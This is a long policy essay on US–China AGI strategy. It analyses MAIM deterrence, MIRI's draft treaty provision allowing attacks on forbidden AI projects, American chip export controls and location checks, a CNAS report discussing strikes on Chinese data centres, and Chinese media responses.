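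*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage in a game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium in the single-round version. The two sides also sabotage each other in the tabletop exercises, whereas MAIM's supporters expect the prospect of sabotage to produce restraint.

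Root finds that the possibility of "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes each make the competition less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, show that repeated play can sometimes let patient countries cooperate, because each can threaten to accelerate if the other does. Repetition can help or hurt, depending on what the players can gain or do to each other between rounds. Both studies find that shared risks such as misuse or loss of control could make cooperation worthwhile if they are serious enough. But Abraham and colleagues point out that a country can punish its rival for breaking an agreement only if it can detect the violation.

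### Mistaking one project for another

In the AI Frontiers essay on observability, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but better algorithms, model designs and uses of data can matter just as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by how much it had achieved at comparatively low cost. Progress could also come too quickly for intelligence services to interpret, or be spread across too many laboratories for them to follow.

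Arnold adds that a rival could reasonably mistake monitoring for theft, because an agent who learns how far the rival has got may also learn how to catch up. A government that fears sabotage also has a strong reason to spread false information that makes its progress look slower than it is.

These problems could lead a state to miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

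Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such dangers come from the race itself. That may mean MAIM doesn't cause them, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. The threat can deter a state only if holding back makes that state safer. If an attacker would sabotage 42% of racing projects and mistakenly sabotage 30% of ordinary ones, a government that held back would reduce its risk by only 12 percentage points.

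A second inequality shows how mistakes look to the state deciding whether to attack. It strikes if

bsH > R

where b is the probability it gives to the project being dangerous, s is the chance that an attack succeeds, H is the harm that success would avert, and R is the expected cost of retaliation. Again with invented numbers, let b be 0.2, s be 0.7, H be 1,000 and R be 100. The expected benefit is 140, so the state attacks a project that it considers 80% likely to be harmless. In fact it would attack any project with more than about a 14% chance of being dangerous.

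A higher risk of retaliation would make the state more careful, but it would also make the threat of sabotage less believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and that China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In the model, if R is above 700, the state never attacks, even when it is certain that the project is dangerous. It attacks a project it considers 90% likely to be dangerous but spares one at 50% only if R is between 350 and 630, and governments can hardly set the harm from a possible war that precisely.

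MAIM may not depend on the saboteur's ability to retaliate, but the saboteur still has to consider whether its target will retaliate. Covert operations reduce this risk, and they can be cheap. Mueller notes that if an attack costs almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success may be enough to justify it. If R is 5 and s is only 0.1, the state attacks any project it considers more than 5% likely to be dangerous. This low threshold may explain why secret sabotage was so common in the exercises that Abecassis describes, and it would give a cautious developer little reason to expect caution to protect it.

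The estimate of harm, H, matters just as much. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. A government that agreed might put H at 300 instead of 1,000, and would then need to think a project was about 48% likely to be dangerous before attacking it. Mueller points out that perceptions matter more here than the truth. He advises a country leading the race not to exaggerate AGI's military benefits, but notes that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate them to attract investment.

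The inequality also leaves out the option of waiting. In the original example, attacking now has a net expected value of 40. If the state could wait until it knew whether the project was dangerous and still have a 60% chance of success, waiting would have a net expected value of 100, because the state would attack only in the one case out of five where the project was dangerous. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces the chance of success below 30%. Better inspections could therefore prevent an attack even if they did not build trust. But if AI progress is very rapid, the state may expect to lose its chance to stop the project before it learns whether the project is dangerous. Arnold describes how this could become a spiral in which each side considers attacking first because it expects the other to do the same.

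### The recursion as a red line

Both inequalities would favor MAIM more if everyone could recognize a dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a recursion as the red line, which would help if the recursion had a clear starting point.

A laboratory might reach the red line gradually, however. Suppose, as an illustration, that one announces that AI did 30% of its research in the spring and 60% in the autumn. A foreign government could not tell from these percentages whether a recursion had begun, because they could refer to lines of code, hours of work or completed experiments. AI might write nearly all of the laboratory's code while people still choose every research question, or it might make the decisions that matter while people still do half the work by some measure.

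The government would also have little reason to trust the numbers. A company looking for investors might exaggerate how much of its research AI can do, while one worried about sabotage might understate it. Satellites and power records could show that a site was busy, but not whether people or AI were designing the experiments. To tell, inspectors would probably need the laboratory's internal records, including who or what proposed each experiment and how often people overruled the AI. A spy might obtain some of these records, but they would be hard to interpret and easy to falsify.

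MIRI raises a related problem, which strategists call salami slicing. A rival can advance in steps so small that none of them seems to justify an attack. The help AI gives researchers is likely to grow smoothly, and general improvements add to it even when nobody is trying to automate AI research. A model that is better at programming, for instance, will usually be better at AI research too. Developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a finished model considerably more capable with further training or better tools.

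Delaney defends imprecise red lines with an example from NATO airspace. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do there before a member country shot it down, but Russia is probably more cautious because that could happen. The example only partly supports MAIM, because NATO can usually track an aircraft by radar even if it is unsure how it would respond, while a state might be unsure whether a rival had started a recursion at all.

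Inspections could fix this, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it might need the inspections to detect one. The state could instead threaten to attack a rival that refused to admit inspectors, since a refusal is easy to see. But a refusal doesn't prove that a project is dangerous, and MIRI expects states to resist that kind of threat as blackmail.

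Even if inspectors gain access, a state may act too late. MIRI argues that waiting until a rival has fully automated its AI research means acting at nearly the last possible moment, however long recursive self-improvement takes.

Hendrycks and Khoja are open to an earlier limit, but MIRI would set it much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, as it does in its draft treaty on superintelligence. Outsiders can observe these activities far more easily than the division of labour inside a laboratory. But this limit would also apply to projects nowhere near a recursion, and MIRI acknowledges that it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

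## A draft treaty that permits attacks on forbidden AI projects

The idea of bombing a data centre to stop an AI project predates MAIM. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), a *TIME* article by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls for a worldwide moratorium on training the most powerful AI systems. Governments would shut down every large cluster of AI chips, cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improve. Governments and armed forces would get no exemption. Yudkowsky writes that if intelligence shows a country outside the agreement is building a cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

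Yudkowsky also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that would make large training runs less likely. This makes sense if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, as he believes, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Someone who puts the risk from AI at a few percent could reasonably refuse to accept the nuclear risk.

His article states the principle but doesn't explain who would check the intelligence, what governments should try before bombing, or what would follow a mistaken strike. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the proposal went well beyond a treaty "with teeth", because it would also apply to countries that had never signed. The treaty MIRI drafted two years later supplies much of the missing procedure, but it too covers countries that never sign.

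### Two versions of the treaty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and its website carries *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Two months later, MIRI's governance researchers released a revised text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They present it as an example for negotiators to adapt and concede that no government is ready to sign it. The book version's drafters note in their annotations that they are not well versed in international law.

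Article XII, on "Protective Actions", is almost the same in both versions. The main difference is the body that reviews an attack afterwards. The book version creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority decides almost everything, so no country has a veto. In the November version, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and it can act only if both agree. Scher and colleagues argue that these two countries will dominate any AI agreement in practice, and that a small council can respond faster.

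The notes also differ in tone. Both versions require members to gather their larger clusters of AI chips into declared sites. The book version says outright that this makes the chips easier to strike, and cites the June 2025 bombing of Natanz and Fordow, the two sites where Iran had agreed to keep its working centrifuges. The November notes describe concentrated chips as easier to "surveil and disable". They add that a government expecting such action is less likely to break the rules, which is MAIM's argument for keeping data centres vulnerable.

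### What Article XII allows

Article XII begins by invoking the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and claims that the speed of the threat may make "pre-emptive actions" necessary. Most of these attacks would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. Lawyers could also dispute whether any treaty can authorize them, because the Charter takes precedence over other treaties, as *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament* (Koplow, 2016) notes.

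**Evidence.** A member may act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is pursuing, or is about to pursue, superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Few governments could prove that a rival meant to build it, so Article II presumes that intent of anyone who exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorization.

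The limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. Both versions ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and ban further training of an existing model with more than 10²³. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴, so a company that repeated that run would count under the treaty as pursuing superintelligence. A FLOP limit is a much clearer red line than a recursion, though it will also cover many projects that are nowhere near dangerous. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

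The text does not define "credible", or name anyone whom the evidence has to convince apart from the government planning to act.

Any member can decide by itself to attack a forbidden AI project. Article XI offers a slower route for disputes between members. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the council can investigate. If the council finds a violation, it may call for sanctions, recommend Protective Actions, or demand that the offender give up hardware. Article XII does not require members to wait for a ruling before they attack, but Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines are short enough that they will.

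**Earlier steps.** Protective Actions should be a last resort, normally after other measures such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. These are only examples, so a government might satisfy the clause without going to the Security Council. If it does appeal, it can go ahead with the action when the Security Council refuses or fails to answer, and the text sets no waiting period. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which members may use force only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives.

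Article XII waives the earlier steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which the treaty does not define. Because the article opens by emphasizing how fast the threat could develop, a government that wanted to act quickly could easily invoke the exception.

The draft treaty's list of permitted measures includes cyber sabotage, seizing chips, taking military action against AI hardware, and disabling facilities that directly enable AI development. This is narrower than MAIM's escalation ladder, which ends with threats against assets unrelated to AI. But the list is only illustrative, so it doesn't rule out measures it omits, such as killing researchers.

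**Limits on aims and harm.** A member may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime, or pursuing wider military goals. The treaty bans permanent occupation but does not mention temporary occupation. Attackers must also minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", so mission requirements take precedence when the two conflict.

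The draft treaty requires an attacker to announce the action publicly when it begins or "as soon as security permits". The attacker must explain the purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, and promise to stop once the target meets stated conditions. If attackers complied promptly, developers would not mistake sabotage for a software fault, as they might under MAIM. But an intelligence service could argue for years that security did not yet permit a statement.

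An attack must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. In the November version, each council member can veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. If certification is one of those decisions, an attacking superpower could veto the finding that would require it to stop.

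Members agree not to retaliate against a "measured" Protective Action, impose sanctions over it, or treat it as aggression. This applies even to the member under attack, so a government would be promising not to hit back after a strike on its own territory if the strike met the treaty's conditions. It would have to judge within hours, long before any review, whether the strike had met them.

The Executive Council then considers whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it was not, the council can impose the same penalties as for any other violation. The listed penalties do not include compensation, and neither version requires the attacker to recuse itself when the council discusses its case. In the book version, the council also reports to a conference of all members.

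### Acting alone, and against outsiders

Most importantly, Article XII lets one member attack before any collective vote, and lets it attack a state that never joined the treaty. Most of the other safeguards depend on the attacker's restraint or apply only after the damage is done.

Scher and colleagues defend extending the treaty to countries that have not joined it, using the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a comparison. That treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea left. MIRI thinks the world could not tolerate even one such failure over superintelligence, as it has with nuclear weapons, because the result would be comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange. The book version also covers countries that withdraw. They must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable their large chip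 clusters, and they can still be attacked afterwards.

If one accepts the premise, a rule that bound only volunteers would be nearly useless, because the most reckless government would stay out. The premise does less to justify letting a country act alone. Speed matters, and if the council had only two members, requiring prior approval would let China or the United States shield itself or a friend. But the council in the book version decides by majority, and it can spend no more than 24 hours seeking consensus before it votes on technical changes. That version could have required a similar emergency vote before an air strike, at least when the target was still months from finishing a data centre.

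The historical examples in the notes do not fill this gap. The Security Council's powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter are a precedent for collective authorization, which Article XII leaves out. The 2025 strikes on Iran show that states sometimes bomb facilities they fear, but no treaty permitted Israel or the United States to carry them out.

### Why MIRI put force in the text

Most arms control treaties don't state that force may be used. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for stating it. They consider deterrence central to the agreement, and think it works better if governments know what will happen to violators. Written rules also let the drafters restrict the use of force, through the limits on aims, the public statement and the review.

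The draft treaty keeps air strikes as a last resort because some leaders may not fear superintelligence. A government convinced that it would be catastrophic needs little deterring, but one that expects it to bring wealth and power might build it unless others could stop it.

Article XII rests on a forecast much like MAIM's, that leaders who understand the danger will be willing to use limited force with or without a treaty. If so, it mainly limits attacks that would happen anyway. But the ban on reprisals also makes an attack less risky, and members' duty to assist or at least not impede "reasonable measures" against outsiders makes it harder to oppose. A government might therefore be more willing to bomb a foreign data centre with the treaty than without it. The drafters partly intend this, since a threat that nobody expects members to carry out would not deter anyone.

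The book version mentions ways to rely less on bombing. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres, or manufacture new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Members could also keep important hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner withdrew from the treaty. The drafters left these measures out to keep the treaty minimal. The measures would restrain members more than outsiders with their own chips.

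### A data centre outside the treaty

Suppose a country that has not joined the treaty builds a data centre with 20,000 chips, each as fast as an Nvidia H100. It says the chips run existing models for hospitals and weather forecasting, and it refuses to admit inspectors. The United States suspects a secret training project.

The country is already doing something the treaty forbids. Only members may own chips that, without supervision, could lead to superintelligence, and the threshold for monitoring is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But Article XII requires evidence of work aimed at superintelligence, and the presumption in Article II applies to excessive training, not to owning chips. The United States therefore needs evidence of a forbidden run, or of a plan to start one soon. That limits it on paper, but in practice American officials could point to the size of the site,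 the secrecy and the refusal, and they don't need anyone else's agreement before they act.

The inspection rules don't help much with outsiders. The council can propose an inspection, but only members have agreed to open a site within 24 hours. Outsiders also have no right to the five-day exchange of explanations, which is only between members. American intelligence might be wrong, and the treaty encourages members to cooperate in detecting outsiders' projects but doesn't require it.

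Washington might then impose sanctions and appeal to the Security Council. If the appeal failed, Washington could attack. It could also skip these steps by calling the situation time-sensitive, since 20,000 such chips running at half their top speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Any idle data centre of that size could do the same, so the exception could cover almost every large cluster outside the treaty.

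The procedure limits how an attack is carried out more than the decision to launch it. The United States could disable the data centre, but it could not use the attack to overthrow the government or seize a port. It would have to name its target and state what would make it stop. The country's air defences, which the United States might have to strike first, are a harder case. They don't directly enable AI development, but the list of measures is open-ended and a commander would say the mission required striking them.

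Suppose the chips really were running hospital software. Under the November version, China could object, but the council could not condemn the attack without American consent. Under the book version, a majority could condemn it over American opposition and call for sanctions. The bombed country is not a member, so under either version it would need a member to file a complaint for it. It also has not promised to refrain from reprisals. Any ally it has inside the treaty has made that promise, but only for attacks that meet the treaty's conditions, and the ally could argue that this one didn't.

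### How the treaty differs from MAIM

Under MAIM, states can negotiate shared red lines, but each decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. The treaty would move some of these decisions to an institution:

| | MAIM | Book version | November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule? | Each state, perhaps through understandings with rivals | Members; a 15-seat council approves updates | Members; the United States and China can each veto updates |
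| Who judges whether someone broke it? | The state considering sabotage | The member considering an attack | The member considering an attack |
| Who reviews the attack? | Nobody | The council by majority, reporting to all members | The United States and China, by consensus |

The biggest improvement is that governments would know the computing limit in advance and members would accept inspection when they joined, so nobody would need to threaten sabotage to get inspections. The limit could still change suddenly, because in both versions the head of the technical body can change it immediately for security reasons, for up to 30 days without the council's approval. A non-member could therefore be exposed to attack over a training run that complied with the treaty's standards when it began, under a rule it had no part in making.

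Members would also have to stop their own dangerous projects. This gives them a better claim to act against other people's projects than a government racing to superintelligence would have. The claim is weaker if the countries that set the limits keep most of the permitted computing power and deny it to outsiders.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a coordinated halt and high under a regime of mutual sabotage like MAIM. These ratings are judgements, and the first seems to depend on nearly everyone joining. A halt enforced through Article XII is itself a threat of sabotage against a determined outsider. MIRI sketches a gradual route to such an agreement. The United States and China would begin with limited transparency, then open secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials and negotiate verifiable limits on training. Efforts to persuade the holdouts would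 begin only after those limits had become an international agreement.

The November version, much like MAIM, would leave the United States and China each to make the most dangerous decision, whether to attack the other, on its own. Either could conclude that the other was cheating, attack without a vote, and then block a finding that it had been wrong. Inspections should make such a mistake less likely, but if one happened, peace would depend on the attacked country keeping its promise not to retaliate.

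## American measures against Chinese AI, and how China reads them

Under MIRI's draft treaty, Washington and Beijing would police AI together. So far, the United States has mostly acted alone to try to slow Chinese AI. It restricts sales of AI chips and of the machines that make them, and some members of Congress want exported chips to report their location or be unable to run for an unauthorized owner. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, discusses how the United States might sabotage or bomb a Chinese AI project. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it. Of these measures, only the export controls are established American policy.

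### Withholding chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls and issued the first broad rules on AI chips in October 2022. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China. This requirement also covers many chips made in foreign factories, because those factories rely on American designs and tools. BIS controls exports of chipmaking machines as well. In a commentary included in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue that the chip controls limit what China can buy today, while the machine controls limit what it can produce for years to come.

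The strictness of a licence requirement depends on how officials treat applications. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse them. Since 15 January, it has considered applications for some chips case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Under the BIS rule, a chip qualifies only if its "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes of data a second. Total processing performance is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits. It performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of about 15,800, and its memory moves about 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so it stays under the old policy.

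Applicants also have to certify that the American market has enough supply, have a third party in the United States test the chips, and check who the customers are and who could use the chips remotely. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), President Trump imposed a 25% tariff at about the same time on covered chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. An H200 from Taiwan has to pass through the United States for testing, so the tariff gives the government a share of the sale. In an earlier, cruder arrangement reported by Newsday, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences.

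National security has been the stated purpose throughout. The Biden administration wanted to keep China from using American chips to develop dangerous AI products. But BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) also cites national security as Trump's reason for letting approved Chinese customers buy the H200. Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers who can't get American chips will build their industry around Huawei's. Egan and James Sanders, also writing for CNAS, think the sales threaten one of American AI's main advantages.

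Fear of Chinese AGI became part of the case for export controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, Biden officials grew more worried that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. The first broad controls came out the month before ChatGPT, so this fear can't fully explain how they began. But anyone who holds these three beliefs about AGI has a reason to go beyond export controls if the controls fail, and MAIM is largely based on the same beliefs.

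The controls have gaps. In 2026, BIS issued guidance that the licence requirement also covers chips bound for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Quartz reported that the question was whether Chinese firms had obtained advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Chinese developers can also make up for a shortage of chips by copying American models. CNAS researchers Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum accuse them of "adversarial distillation", which means gaining unauthorized access to those models and extracting their capabilities. CNAS says export controls have left China short of computing power, which is consistent with estimates of Huawei's output by the Council on Foreign Relations and Epoch AI. A shortage makes a project slower and more expensive, but the developer has years to find a way around it.

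By 2026, Beijing as well as Washington was reportedly restricting Chinese purchases of American chips. A Commerce Department official, David Peters, told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200 chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, the podcast *AI, Honestly* (2026) reported that Washington had cleared sales to ten Chinese technology companies but Beijing had told its companies not to buy. In early September, CNAS still listed whether and how to restrict chips and chipmaking technology among the big decisions ahead of Xi's visit to Washington.

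### Chips that report their location

Peters also told Congress that the United States was doing more to stop chip smuggling. One way to catch smugglers is to check where chips are by having each one answer a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and answer take ten milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that chip can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster. A slow answer proves less, since ordinary network congestion could explain it. This method also can't show what the chip is being used for.

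Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips and make exporters tell BIS if a chip turned up in an unauthorized place. Reuters reported that month that Representative Bill Foster was preparing a stricter bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence.

Foster's idea is much closer to sabotage than a location check is. A location check helps enforce an existing rule, but a chip that needs permission to start could, depending on its design, let the American government shut down a foreign data centre without hacking or bombing it. The people who proposed MAIM and those who drafted MIRI's treaty have also suggested off-switches, but joint or mutual ones. China has no comparable control over American data centres, so a switch in exported American chips would give this power only to the United States.

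On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" (hidden means of outside access or control) in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, for the Chinese market to comply with American rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking in exported chips, and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit documents.

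Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (August 2025) that nobody should build a secret control into a chip, because criminals and hostile states could exploit it. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say so. The Chinese regulator also had reason to voice suspicion publicly, since doubts about American chips help Chinese chipmakers, and it published no technical proof that the H20 had a back door.

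The suspicion did not depend on such proof. A Chinese official could believe Nvidia about the H20 and still worry that Congress would require a shut-off in the next chip, or that Nvidia could add one in a software update. The same worry may explain why Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200. According to *AI, Honestly*, Beijing was concerned about depending on foreign chips and about the requirement that they pass through American territory before delivery. American officials regard the testing there as a safeguard, but a Chinese buyer who remembers the H20 dispute would also see it as a chance for Americans to tamper with the chips.

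If China runs its most advanced AI on its own chips, any remote shut-off built into American chips will not affect that AI. This makes Chinese AI safer from quiet interference, but a future American government that decided it had to stop a Chinese project would have one less non-violent option and would have to rely more on hacking or missiles.

### What Stokes recommended

Stokes does not predict in *Superpowers and AGI* whether or when AGI will arrive. He assumes a world in which it is imminent or already exists, and considers what American and Chinese leaders would do in four phases:

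- Both countries are pursuing AGI.
- One of them is about to achieve it.
- One has it and the other doesn't.
- Both have it.

He warns that these phases could blur if AGI doesn't arrive at a single moment that others can observe. This is a serious problem for anyone planning a strike, because the reasons for attacking depend on the phase. An attack during the second phase would be preventive and might stop China from getting AGI. By the third phase, China could already be using AGI to defend itself, or could have copied it to other sites.

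Much of the report weakens the case for an attack. Stokes thinks AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at an acceptable cost, and might fail. He also says that Beijing is paying more attention to AGI, but that Chinese developers are less focused on it than Silicon Valley is, and may remain so. An American government that bombed a Chinese data centre to stop AGI could therefore be attacking a project with some other aim, or preventing a smaller advantage than it feared.

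The passages on sabotage and bombing describe what a "laggard state", which could be either country, might do about a rival's AGI. It could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or hacking. Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама* (a Bulgarian news report whose title means "Adviser to Obama") reports Stokes's view that a cyberattack might not lead to large-scale retaliation, because states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal conduct short of war. That seems right for spying, but an attack that destroyed a country's most valuable AI project would do far more damage than most operations states have learned to tolerate, so past restraint is weak evidence of how Beijing would react.

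Stokes calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. He notes that conventional weapons can destroy data centres, but writes that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed with each other. He acknowledges the danger of escalation, but Dir.bg objects that he does not work out how China would probably respond.

Stokes makes nine recommendations, including that the government hold a scenario exercise to "test when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from developing AGI. He also wants Washington to open diplomatic channels on AI with China and with allies, keep American technology from helping Chinese AI, and find better ways to track what goes into AGI and how capable frontier systems are. If China gets AGI first, he wants the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal it. Theft would not address loss of control,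 which Stokes also counts among the dangers.

An exercise with real intelligence officers could show that an attack would be a mistake. In the tabletop games that Abecassis described, sabotage slowed AI development but did not stop it, and the result might be the same here. But the exercise would also help agencies prepare for an attack. Guancha's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) ("'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres") reported that Stokes said at an online event on 3 September that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervening. A Chinese intelligence service that saw American agencies collecting this information could not easily tell whether it was for an exercise or a target list.

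### How the headlines changed it

Within days, many news outlets had presented the exercise as a call for bombing. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributes this advice to Stokes. WinFuture's German headline, which begins *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026), says that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. Joe Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) was closer to the report.

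TechRadar and Wilkins quote the same sentence about sabotaging the leading state's systems, but Wilkins introduces it by saying that the United States "could" do this, while TechRadar says that it "should". Both also write that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, though he explicitly avoids predicting whether it will arrive.

The bombing version then spread beyond the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that includes the United States, runs a website that monitors AI incidents. Its entry *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that calls the strikes a "recommendation". The OECD notes that the site's entries do not represent its official views, but a reader in Beijing could still find the claim on an OECD website.

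The headlines had some basis, since Stokes included strikes among the options that the government should examine. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, objected to the idea of strikes. According to Guancha, he warned of a war between two nuclear powers and called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might use them in the future. His objection applies to any preventive attack on AI, including those that MAIM relies on.

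### Chinese reactions

The angriest response came from Global Times, which is owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*. Its September editorial called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The newspaper argued that CNAS was close enough to the US government that its extreme ideas could become policy. It noted that CNAS's founders included Kurt Campbell, later the White House coordinator for the region, and that Stokes had worked in the White House himself.

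They also misread Stokes, who had said that policymakers needed to work backwards "from the science to the policy implications", meaning that they should first understand the technology. The editorial quotes this correctly but treats it as an admission that "policy impact" had been the aim all along. The mistake may have come from translation, since Guancha's Chinese version uses the word *yingxiang*, which can mean either "implications" or "impact".

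Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, condemned the report too, but said that a think tank report is not a US government decision. It accused individual American politicians and think tank analysts of militarizing technology. It said China's consistent position is that AI should serve people, that humans must keep control of its military uses, and that countries should not turn technology into a weapon or a contest between blocs.

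Neither article is a statement of Chinese government policy. Global Times is much closer to the Party than an American newspaper is to the White House, but its editorials are often harsher than Chinese diplomacy. The government gave its own position on export controls in October 2022, when Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing them to preserve its technological hegemony. The H20 summons was also an official act, although the regulator framed it as a matter of product security and users' data.

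Chinese scholars of security and AI tend to take a different tone. Zhang Tuosheng, who sits on the academic committee of Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy (CISS), urged the two governments to resume their talks on AI and make military AI an important part of them, according to The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025). An article from Tsinghua CISS accepts that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but argues that instability from AI-enabled cyber operations in one country can quickly spread to others. Fudan University's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), a commentary on a RAND report, expresses concern that the debate has split between those who want to advance as fast as possible and those who see AI as a threat to human existence.

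These scholars write about shared risks, not about MAIM or the threat of American bombs, so their work is weak evidence of how Chinese experts would judge a preventive strike. It does show that some Chinese experts discuss AI's dangers in terms American analysts would recognize. Someone who fears an accidental crisis has good reason to object to secret sabotage by any country.

### One policy or several

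Global Times treats the export controls and the talk of strikes as parts of the same campaign. Its editorial says containment of Chinese technology "has slipped from a contest over rules into fantasies of force", and calls the report a preview of American pressure pushed to its limit. The editorial attributes both to a common motive, but it also distinguishes rules from force and treats bombing as something that would be new. It mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with strikes.

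A Chinese reader could cite Stokes's recommendations as evidence of a single policy, since the same list includes the exercise on intervention and the advice to keep American technology away from Chinese AI. An American official could reply that governments always consider extreme options and reject most of them. The official could also point out that the United States has been trying to sell China the H200 chip, which does not look like steadily tightening containment.

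China's actions suggest that it treats the measures as connected but not equivalent. It has responded to the export controls by protesting and supporting its own chipmakers. When members of Congress proposed tracking chips, its regulator questioned the manufacturer. Neither response involved military action or ended talks with Washington. The measures are connected because a country that relies on American chips is vulnerable to an embargo, to tampering and perhaps to a remote shut-off. Domestic chips reduce all of these risks, so Beijing can prepare for the worst of them without deciding how likely it is.

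Strategists who treat chip controls as a mild alternative to sabotage face a difficulty if Chinese leaders expect each measure to lead to the next. Those leaders may respond to a new licence rule partly as a warning of what could follow, and American officials would then find it hard to send a limited signal, even with a modest measure. Alternatively, years of export controls without violence might convince Beijing that talk of strikes is bluster, and MAIM would lose credibility as a threat.

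### Talks alongside the pressure

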